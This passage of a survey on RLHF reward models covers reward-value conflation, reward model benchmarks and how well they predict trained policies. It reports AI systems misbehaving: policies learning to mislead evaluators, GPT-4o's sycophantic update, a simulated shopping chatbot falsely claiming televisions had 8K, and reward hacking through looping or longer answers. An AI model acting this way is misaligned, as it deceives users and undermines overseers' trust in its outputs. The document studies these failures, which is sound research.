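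The programming reward imitated the evaluators well. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between evaluators, while the correlation between correctness and their verdicts was only 0.49. After training, faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test an evaluator wrote. One passed 27% of the full set of tests for its problem, while the untrained model's faulty program for the same problem passed 58% but was easier to catch.

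In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original paper's code and found that the reward models for question answering never received the passage, so they could score arguments only on how right they sounded. The policy received such a short extract that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from it, so on those questions it could learn to be persuasive but not to be correct.

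They repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. When they kept the newer model but again withheld the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the policy, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

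Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retest the other two rewards, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut off. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but argue that these experiments provide little evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

Human evaluators who had the passage in front of them accepted up to 70% of the wrong answers. A reward model that perfectly fit labels collected this way would repeat those mistakes. But the question-answering experiments are weak evidence that a policy will learn to exploit such mistakes when it could learn to answer correctly instead.

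### When people reward the means

Annotators can also judge well but answer the wrong question. Alice eats vegetables for her health. Her choice isn't a mistake, but an assistant will misread it if it infers that she likes the taste. Marklund and colleagues use an environment with only three states to show how much damage this kind of misreading can do.

We can call the states waiting, preparation and success. Each step in waiting earns 0, each step in preparation earns −1, and success earns a large reward M. An agent that tries to leave waiting has a small probability ε of reaching preparation at each step. From preparation it can stay or move to success, and from success it returns to waiting.

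Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1%. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19 points, or 0.19 per step, which is the most any policy can earn. The worst policy stays in preparation and earns −1 per step.

A state's value, unlike its reward, includes what it is likely to lead to. Preparation is unpleasant, but success is one step away, so its value is 18.6 points higher than that of waiting. The value of success is 19.8 points higher. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward "conflates" reward and value if, apart from harmless shifts and scaling, it equals:

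(1 − β) × reward + β × value

With β at 10%, the learned reward is 0.96 for preparation and 19.98 for success. Staying in preparation earns 0.96 per step, while the full round earns 0.21. The best policy for the learned reward is therefore to stay in preparation forever, which is the worst policy for the true reward.

In this example, the policy goes wrong once β exceeds about 6%. If M is 1,000 and ε is 1 in 10,000, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. The researchers proved that for any fixed minimum β, however small, the best policy for the learned reward is the worst possible one for the true reward if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

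People comparing two short clips of an agent's behavior tend to prefer the one that ends closer to success because they care about what happens next, so their labels reflect value. Standard training assumes that they counted only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant if each clip shows a single step, both clips start from the same state and people take value into account. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

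The learned reward in this proof fits the labels perfectly. In the example with M = 20, people shown an agent in preparation would prefer, 77% of the time, that it move on to success rather than stay. The learned scores of 19.8 for success and 18.6 for preparation imply the same percentage. But a policy trained on those scores stays in preparation, because after success it would return to waiting, which scores 0.

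Marklund and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to use a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

### Does the theorem apply to chatbots?

The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact formula for conflation to be too strict for real cases. They think the danger is greatest when states with high rewards are hard to revisit, and when the agent can keep returning to a state with a low reward but a high value. The agent must also earn rewards over many steps.

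Chatbot training often doesn't meet that last condition. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) that the training of systems such as ChatGPT treats each response as a complete task, even though conversations continue. A policy that earns its whole reward from one response has no intermediate state to linger in. The developer then wants annotators to judge a response by what it will lead to, as long as they predict the consequences correctly.

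The risk returns if developers train a chatbot on the total reward from a long conversation. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands obsessively. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer periods. If the reward model learned from professionals' choices between transcripts, it might give a high score to each minute of resistance. The AI therapist could then get more total reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely than by curing the patient, who would no longer need the exercise.

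Even in long conversations, the outcome depends on how people choose. Knox and colleagues argue that people often judge a decision by comparing it with the best one available. A reward model trained on such choices learns an "advantage", which is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for the others. They proved that using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged. Because no action scores above 0, prolonging a conversation can't increase the total reward.

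In the preparation state, for example, moving on has an advantage of 0 and staying has an advantage of −1.19. The values of success and preparation differ by the same amount, so both sets of scores predict that people will choose moving on 77% of the time. We therefore can't tell from people's choices in that state which set of scores the reward model should learn, even though training on the advantage gives the best policy and training on the value gives the worst.

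Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores is harmless for single responses, but in a long conversation the policy can influence which prompts come next. If the reward model adds a point to every response to a confused user, the policy scores higher by keeping the user confused. Knox and colleagues found a similar weakness in learned advantages. When estimation errors push the best action's score above 0, the policy can raise its total score by going around in a loop.

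### A poor choice of signal

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the behavior to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a fuller account. The company trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the new signal, so how much that signal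 contributed is uncertain.

The ratings may have accurately recorded what users liked. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable responses. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model that predicted the ratings perfectly would therefore have favored some responses that OpenAI had said it didn't want.

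Testing on users couldn't show whether the target was right either, because it shared the training signal's flaw of relying on what users liked at the time. Before launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at measures such as their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user data.

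A later case is harder to classify. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in late 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality meant to be playful. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned them about 78 times as often as other responses did.

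OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the outputs with these words. The habit of using these words also spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions, even though OpenAI had applied the reward only to responses with those instructions. The company thinks that reusing the model's outputs as training examples reinforced the habit. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and picked up the habit too.

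OpenAI did not explain how it had built the reward. If the reward was supposed to measure playfulness and gave too many points to one kind of joke, it overweighted a feature. But even a perfect judge of single responses might have scored the goblins highly, since one mention can be charming. The company wanted a chatbot that was playful without repeating itself across millions of conversations, and nobody can judge that from one response at a time. In that sense, the target was also wrong. The spread to other personalities was a separate problem in how the policy generalized.

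### Judging scores by social norms

In *Misaligned by Reward*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested whether reward models favor socially desirable text, but not how well the models fit their own labels. They converted five existing datasets into pairs and scored the pairs with five public reward models and two chat models.

The safety test has 1,183 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe response. The moral stories test pairs a version of a story that follows a social norm with one that breaks it. The ethics test draws on several schools of moral philosophy, so the right choice may be the more reasonable excuse in one part and the more pleasant situation in another. The gender test has 240 pairs of sentences that are identical except for a male or female pronoun. Neither sentence is the right answer, so an unbiased model should pick each version about half the time.

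| Model | Safety | Moral stories | Ethics | Picks female version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant Pythia 6.9B | 54% | 55% | 60% | 24% |
| OpenAssistant Pythia 1.4B | 55% | 57% | 58% | 41% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 67% | 63% | 67% | 50% |
| Beaver 7B | 14% | 70% | 49% | 96% |
| RM-Gemma 2B | 41% | 68% | 54% | 41% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B (chat model) | 66% | 47% | 51% | 70% |
| Mixtral 8x7B (chat model) | 71% | 39% | 52% | 68% |

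No model did well on everything. Beaver was the best on moral stories and by far the worst on safety, where it scored 14%. That is much worse than guessing, so Beaver must have consistently favored the unsafe responses. A reward model could do this while fitting its labels perfectly if the labels recorded only helpfulness, because the unsafe response is often the one that does what the user asked. It could also do this because it fit its labels badly. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not measure the fit, so we can't tell from their results whether Beaver had the wrong target or was inaccurate.

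The choice of norm matters most in the fifth dataset, which tests for stereotypes. Each of its 2,123 examples has a short context and three continuations, one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one unrelated to the context. Between the first two, most models favored the stereotype. The largest Pythia model chose it 61% of the time.

The researchers also paired the stereotype with the unrelated continuation and labeled the unrelated one as preferred. Qwen favored the unrelated continuation 62% of the time, while most of the other models favored the stereotype. Ghazaryan and Dönmez recognize that this comparison mainly measures coherence, and describe a trade-off between avoiding stereotypes and respecting the context. A developer who wants relevant answers could reasonably reject the label.

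The moral stories also involve a choice of norm. The researchers removed the sentence stating the norm to test whether the models would apply it anyway. But they kept the consequences of each action, so a model might have given the happier ending a higher score regardless of whether the action was right. All the datasets are in English and reflect their creators' assumptions. The reward models date from 2024 or earlier. Many test pairs look nothing like chatbot answers, so unfamiliar text may explain some errors. The researchers did not train policies on the scores.

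### Is there a target apart from the labels?

A skeptic might object that without labels there is no fact about the target. A critic who calls users' ratings the wrong target may only mean that someone else should have been the judge. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) strengthen this doubt in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, where they argue that costs, rewards and preferences are different kinds of thing. If so, turning choices into a reward may create a new quantity, in which case the reward couldn't be an incorrect measurement of an existing one.

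One reply is that better-informed people can check the labels. For the questions about long passages, the answer key came from three to five readers with no time limit. Their answers are labels too, but they establish what people conclude after reading carefully, which someone judging in three minutes can get wrong. Medical experts could likewise discover that annotators had preferred a confident answer with a mistake in it. This works only if the experts can spot the mistake and the developer listens to them.

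Another reply is to wait for the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated a shopping chatbot that knew the features of three products, which the customer could learn only by asking. A language model played the customer. The researchers scored each purchase by its result:

- No purchase scored 0.
- A product that lacked what the customer needed scored −1.
- A suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

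When the chatbot was trained on ratings given right after the conversation, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose, but the average result of their purchases fell below zero. In one case, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot falsely claimed that two of the options had it. The researchers then had the customer rate the conversation after learning how the purchase had turned out. Chatbots trained on these later ratings admitted that none of the televisions had 8K, and both satisfaction and results improved.

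A language model simulates the outcome, so real customers don't have to buy bad televisions. Liang and colleagues argue that even an imperfect simulation can help, since the chatbot can't improve the simulated product by exaggerating. They also report better results and higher satisfaction in a study with real people. Someone still has to decide which outcome counts. Their formula counts price and one requirement, so a customer who cared about how the television looked would need another formula. For advice about careers or health, the outcome may take years to appear and have many causes besides the advice.

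A developer can also write down what it wants before collecting labels. OpenAI could call the GPT-4o update a mistake by its own standard because its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. But written rules need interpretation. A rule against flattery doesn't determine how much to encourage a nervous beginner, so the developer may end up asking annotators to decide.

The skeptic can answer that each of these checks just replaces one judgment with another. That is true, but when the judgments conflict, a developer may have good reason to trust one over another. Most people who bought a television for its 8K resolution would trust their opinion of it after unpacking it more than the rating they gave in the shop. The objection is stronger when nobody can name a better check. If a developer's only aim for a chatbot's playfulness is to match what users like, then users' considered choices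 can't be wrong about how playful it should be.

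## What do reward model benchmarks measure, and do they predict how the trained policy turns out?

A developer can find out whether a reward model produces a good chatbot by training one with it, but that is slow and expensive. A benchmark is a faster, cheaper substitute that uses a fixed set of prompts and responses for which someone has already decided which responses are better. Malik and colleagues report that an average reward model with 8 billion parameters takes about eight minutes to evaluate on their benchmark, RewardBench 2. A benchmark also needs less information than distances such as EPIC and STARC, which require the target's score for every response rather than only a judgment of which response is better.

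### How benchmarks decide which response is right

RewardBench (2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), the pairs come from existing chatbot tests, working and buggy versions of programs, and requests that a chatbot should or shouldn't refuse.

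A reward model could do well on some of these pairs by preferring the shorter solution. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* that people wrote the right solutions in the math section, while a version of GPT-4 without RLHF wrote the wrong ones. The human solutions skip steps and average 219 tokens, compared with 407 for machine-written solutions.

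In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such giveaways by having the same language model write both the right and wrong responses to most prompts. In one example, the right response states that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A public reward model scored the right response 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but it gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong one.

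Each RM-Bench response comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Comparing the three correct versions with the three incorrect ones gives nine comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues call a comparison "hard" if the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward, one of the best of the nearly 40 reward models they tested, was right 70.1% of the time overall but only 46.6% of the time on hard comparisons. The label "hard" fits reward models that favor detail and formatting, but these comparisons may be easier than the others for recent reward models that penalize length.

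Frick and colleagues built a two-part benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). The first part contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. The second contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from a single language model. The researchers left out most prompts that the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong, because the responses to those prompts differ little in correctness.

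According to Malik and colleagues, RMB (2024) takes prompts from real conversations and uses a language model to judge the responses. A reward model with a perfect score therefore agrees with that judge even when the judge is wrong.

| Benchmark | Source of the right answer | Responses compared | Metric | Errors it can detect | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Existing test sets, with hand-checked labels | 2 | Accuracy | Failure on fairly clear cases | Spurious features that point to the right response |
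| RM-Bench | Answer keys, program tests, human checks | 3 right and 3 wrong | Accuracy by style | Reliance on length and formatting | Other spurious features, miscalibration |
| RMB | A language model's verdicts | More than 2 | Agreement with the judge | Departures from the judge's preferences | Errors that the judge shares |
| PPE, human votes | Chatbot Arena users | 2 | Accuracy, rank correlations, confidence measures | Mismatch with users' preferences, some overconfidence | A wrong target, if users like bad answers |
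| PPE, correctness | Answer keys and program tests | 2 to 32 | Accuracy, results of best-of-N | Preferring popular answers to correct ones, mild overoptimization | Errors about tone or advice |
| RewardBench 2 | Programs, rubrics, language models, human checks | 4, or more for Ties | Accuracy, plus score gaps for Ties | Factual and instruction-following errors, arbitrary preferences | Disagreement among users, most miscalibration |

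All these benchmarks can test a reward model under some kinds of distribution shift, if their prompts or responses differ from its training data. But their responses are collected before anyone trains a policy on the reward model's scores, so the benchmarks can't show how the reward model will score the unusual responses that training produces. They also can't show whether the answer a benchmark marks as correct is the one a particular developer wants.

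### RewardBench 2 up close

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. For most of them, the reward model must score one right response above three wrong ones, so random guessing gets 25%. The last column of the table shows the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the ranking published with the benchmark.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response right | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
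| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree that it is accurate | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program confirms that it follows a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | It matches the most common answer from several language models, checked by hand | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as a written rubric requires | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the user's question and not a slightly different one | 98.4 |
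| Ties | 102 | It is one of several equally good answers | 81.2 |

The leading model's overall score, 84.1, is the unweighted average of its scores in the six domains. Because Ties has fewer prompts than Focus, each Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as each Focus prompt. The leading model has 8 billion parameters but beat several reward models with 70 billion.

One Ties prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow." The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another. Suppose it gives red 3.0, green 2.8, blue 2.5 and brown 1.0. The gap of 1.5 between blue and brown is larger than the spread of 0.5 among the right answers, so the model passes both parts of the test. If the scores were 5, 2, 1.5 and 1 instead, it would still rank the answers correctly, but it would favor red over blue by much more than blue over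 brown. A policy trained on those scores would mostly learn to answer "red". Doubling all the scores doesn't affect the result, so the test can't detect a reward model whose gaps are all too wide by the same factor.

About 70% of the prompts come from people's previously unreleased conversations with chatbots. Many other benchmarks reuse prompts from the tests that developers run on finished chatbots. Training a reward model on those tests could both raise its benchmark score and make the policies it produces seem good.

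Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from comparing the right response with three wrong ones instead of one. If a reward model ranks the right response above any one wrong response 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it ranks the right response above all three about 73% of the time (0.9³). Developers may also have tuned their reward models to the original benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions agreed less closely for existing reward models than for ones they had trained themselves.

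Rewording a benchmark's text is another way to look for such tuning. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered prompts and responses, for example by adding typos or paraphrasing. They also trained reward models to withstand these changes. Outputs produced using these models won up to 59% of comparisons with outputs produced using a standard reward model.

### From accuracy to a trained policy

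In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran the cleanest test of whether accuracy matters. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each reward model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as imperfect versions of it, which gave 90 combinations.

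For each combination, they compared a policy optimized on the imperfect reward with one optimized on the gold reward:

result = (gold score of the policy − starting gold score) / (gold score of the gold-trained policy − starting gold score)

If training on the gold reward raises the gold score by 2 points and training on the imperfect reward raises it by 1.5, the result is 0.75.

Wen and colleagues measured reward models' accuracy on RewardBench's prompts and responses and compared it with the quality of the resulting policies. The Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings match, was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. More accurate reward models therefore tended to produce better policies, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

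Such differences wouldn't occur if the reward models' only errors were independent, normally distributed noise, because accuracy would then determine how much the gold reward rises with each point of a reward model's score. Some of the trained reward models were far from the curve this theory predicts. With one choice of gold reward, the gold score hardly declined as best-of-N selection became stronger, while with another it declined for nearly every imperfect reward model. Accuracy can't distinguish these cases because it counts errors without regard to how optimization will exploit them.

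Malik and colleagues used a wider range of reward models. To test best-of-N, they had 113 of them pick the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model trained to follow instructions but not yet on preferences. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average result of the chosen responses on seven tests of math, coding, knowledge and other skills. They chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got so many answers right that the choice of reward model mattered less. The correlation might therefore be lower for a strong chatbot.

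The results were different with PPO. The researchers trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models and averaged its scores on nine tests. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tulu line, trained on prompts like those used for PPO | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
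| Three from the Tulu line, trained on flipped labels | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two from the Tulu line, trained on other prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first row, reward models almost 19 points apart on the benchmark produced nearly equal policies. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5, and the one that scored 68.5 produced a slightly worse policy. A very low score did predict a bad policy, so the benchmark could identify broken reward models but couldn't rank the decent ones.

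### When the reward model comes from another lineage

The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but PPO training with them barely improved the policy. Changing the KL penalty didn't close the gap.

The Tulu policy and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training, so it would be misleading to describe these reward models as coming from a different family. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend that the reward model and the policy share a lineage, including that later training. They tested only reward models that split text into tokens the same way the policy does, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with an unrelated base model.

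Nobody has established why the mismatch hurts. The Llama-based reward models were good at choosing among the starting policy's responses, so they could evidently judge its writing, but problems appeared once training changed the policy. One possible cause is the low reward variance that Razin and colleagues studied, which can make a policy learn slowly even from accurate scores. Another is a bias toward text that resembles the output of the reward model's own base model. In a separate test with 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models ranked text from their own base model or its relatives slightly higher than other reward models did. Training might then make a Tulu policy write more like Llama without making it more capable. The training experiment included only three Llama-based reward models, too few to separate these explanations.

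The same experiment suggests that switching benchmarks wouldn't have helped. The three Llama-based reward models scored about 89 on RewardBench, higher than any of the nine that worked well, and they also scored highly on RM-Bench and PPE's correctness tests. Across all 17 reward models, scores on the different benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.89 to 0.98. The three reward models trained on flipped labels probably inflate those figures, since any reasonable benchmark would put them last.

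### Why the studies disagree

Frick and colleagues tested nine public reward models. Each one scored 16 responses by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers paired the top response to each prompt with a lower-ranked one and trained a policy on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). They then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days, alongside a few unmodified models for comparison, and collected 12,190 votes.

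The best policy had an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the untrained model. On Arena's scale, that lead means winning about 55% of comparisons. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained model, including the one trained with a 340-billion-parameter reward model, but these differences were within the margin of error.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these results. This isn't a reason to choose a low-scoring reward model, because Frick and colleagues deliberately picked popular reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the scores covered a narrow range. Within such a range, other differences between the models can easily outweigh whatever the benchmark measures, especially if some developers had tuned their reward models to it.

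Accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted the Arena results much better, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. But that estimate is imprecise because it is based on nine reward models, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also found their best predictor after comparing many metrics and categories. Using votes from the same website for both the benchmark and the outcome also helps the correlation. PPE's correctness tests predicted the votes less well.

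Newer experiments have found weaker links between a reward model's accuracy and how the trained policy turns out. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model as the gold reward to score the results. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the rise in gold score stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. *R-Align* (2026) describes two generative reward models with similar scores on three benchmarks. When each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on independent tests while the other collapsed.

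| Study | Reward models compared | Optimization | Judge of the final policy | Correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, differing in flipped labels | Best-of-N, and PPO without a KL penalty | Another of the ten | 0.75 for best-of-N, 0.61 for PPO |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 high-scoring public ones | DPO | Human votes | Negative for RewardBench, 0.77 for PPE |
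| Malik and colleagues | 113 for best-of-N, 17 for PPO | Best-of-16, and PPO with a KL penalty | Tests of skills | 0.87 for best-of-N, only a rough signal for PPO |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 with a wide range of scores | A simpler relative of PPO | A public reward model | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of reward models. Flipping labels changes how many errors a reward model makes but not its base model or training prompts, so reward models made this way differ mostly in accuracy. Public reward models also differ in lineage, training data and the size of their score gaps.

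How well a benchmark predicts the outcome also depends on the type of optimization. Best-of-N only selects from what the starting policy writes, while reinforcement learning can change what the policy writes. Wen and colleagues found a sign of this when they varied the quality of the test responses. Accuracy predicted best-of-N results most closely when the test compared middling responses with poor ones. It predicted PPO results most closely when the test compared very good responses with middling ones, presumably because the trained policy writes more of the very good ones.

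The studies also differ in which point of training they report. Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate version of each policy across several training settings. This makes sense because a developer would also keep the best version, but it hides any later decline. *R-Align* tested the policy repeatedly during training, so the policy's collapse was visible.

Accuracy on one kind of prompt can predict results on the same kind with best-of-N, but not always with PPO. With best-of-N, accuracy on coding prompts correlated at 0.72 with results on coding prompts but only 0.24 with results on math prompts. With PPO, accuracy on math prompts correlated at only 0.15 with results on math prompts. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on one kind of prompt affects the policy's answers to others.

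### What makes a better test

Kim and colleagues focused on math, where right and wrong answers are clear, and compared 16 ways of building a benchmark. They first measured how badly each of 14 reward models failed under best-of-N selection from up to 1,024 responses. If f is the curve of true reward for the true reward itself, and g the curve for the reward model, their "degree of overoptimization" is:

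γ = area between f and g / area under f

A γ near 0 means the reward model selects about as well as the true reward would. Measuring γ for one reward model takes more than 500,000 model runs, so the researchers looked for a benchmark that predicts γ and takes much less computation. The table shows r² for one of their two policies, where r² is the share of the variation in γ that the benchmark score accounts for.

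| Right responses | Wrong responses | r² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 written by a person | 1 from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 restyled versions of a GPT-4o response | 0.21 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 9 from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |
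| 3 from randomly chosen models | 3 from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The first row is RewardBench's design for math. Replacing the writers raised r² from 0.03 to 0.82 while the test still compared only two responses. Adding more responses helped further, but only if they came from different models. Different models are likely to make different mistakes, all of which the reward model has to recognize, whereas versions of one answer repeat the same mistake. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* also found that comparing one right solution with many wrong ones predicted the policy's results much better than RewardBench did.

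Wen and colleagues found a smaller benefit from adding responses. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. When they held the number of human comparisons fixed, extra responses still helped for best-of-N but not noticeably for PPO. The expected calibration error was almost useless as a predictor, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. Drawing all the test responses from the policy's own starting model didn't reliably help.

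A benchmark can also fit one kind of optimization too closely. Kim and colleagues' γ comes from best-of-N, and the benchmark designs that best predicted it weren't the best predictors of PPO results. One design had an r² of about 0.9 for γ but 0.74 for PPO, while another design's r² for PPO exceeded 0.83. Averaging over all pairs predicted PPO results better than requiring the right response to beat every wrong one. Kim and colleagues advise using γ as a check on a benchmark, not as its goal.

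Kim and colleagues' approach also did better than RewardBench and RM-Bench when they extended it to code and safety. On safety, RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with best-of-16 results, although Liu and colleagues had reported a strong positive correlation with PPO results. A language model judged the safety results, and Kim and colleagues found its judgments unstable.

For some uses, the best way to improve a benchmark is to test what the developer cares about. *Personalized RewardBench* reports that its scores correlate better with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do when the goal is to satisfy individual users. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's performance on its weakest category of prompts predicted the human votes better than its average performance did. When they measured accuracy on human votes, the correlation peaked at 0.80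 when they gave weight to the weakest categories. They suspect that training can exploit a weakness in any one category.

### Errors that do no harm

Shang and colleagues argue that a reward model's wrong rankings can sometimes help training. In their example, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. If the starting policy writes the mediocre response much more often than the best one, reinforcement learning on the true reward first makes the mediocre response almost certain. The policy then rarely writes the best response, so it can stay stuck for a long time. When the researchers wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1, the policy learned to write the best one without this delay. They proved, for a simplified kind of policy, that the time saved can be arbitrarily large.

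They turned this idea into a test called harm-aware accuracy. Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B, but the reward model gives A 0.3 and B 0.5, while the policy's responses score 1.2 on average. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error. But training tends to make responses with below-average scores rarer, so the policy is unlikely to learn to write B, and harm-aware accuracy doesn't count it. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations with that improvement also stayed below 0.4.

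The results of such a test depend on the policy, even when the prompts and responses are the same. A score of 0.5 may be below average for a strong policy and above average for a weak one. No single leaderboard can account for these differences, but a developer who already has a policy can estimate its average score from a sample of its responses.

### Should the resulting policy define quality?

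Frick and colleagues argue that, in principle, only the performance of the trained language model matters. Users interact only with that model, so a benchmark error that never affects its behavior may not be worth fixing. Judging a reward model by the policy it trains also reveals errors on responses that no benchmark contains, because the policy produces such responses during training. *Nemotron-Cascade (2025)* reports an example. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to get higher scores by writing longer answers, whereas response lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The paper concludes that this kind of vulnerability mattered more to the outcome than RewardBench scores did.

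But the resulting policy depends on much more than the reward model, as Casper and colleagues warned. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) also lists the training data and the way the policy samples its responses among the things that obscure a reward's effect. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, the Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 for best-of-16 and among the worst for PPO, though their scores didn't change between the two tests. Judging them by the resulting policy would therefore rate the same reward models excellent in one test and poor in the other.

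Judging a reward model by the policy it trains can also favor a model that scores responses incorrectly. In Shang and colleagues' example, a reward model that scores a decent response as low as a terrible one produces a good policy sooner than the true reward does. A developer who later used the same reward model to filter answers would throw out the decent ones.

Wen and colleagues' formula removes some of the optimizer's influence because it compares two policies trained with the same settings, one of them on a gold reward. If PPO is working badly, it should hurt the gold-trained policy too. Some of the optimizer's influence remains, since a faulty reward can occasionally be easier to learn from than the gold one. Developers without a gold reward can't use the formula, but they can repeat the training with different settings, as Malik and colleagues did with the KL penalty. A failure that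 persists is less likely to come from one bad setting, though it may still come from the pairing of reward model and policy.

These complications hardly matter to someone choosing a reward model for one planned training run, because they need to test only that pairing of reward model and policy. Malik and colleagues advise such developers to take the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model and use it to train one from the same lineage as their policy, instead of using the high-scoring model itself. A developer who wants to repair a reward model needs more than the policy's final score, because they can't tell from it whether the fault lies in the labels, the reward model's scores or the training run.

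## When a reward model fails, how can one tell which kind of error is to blame?

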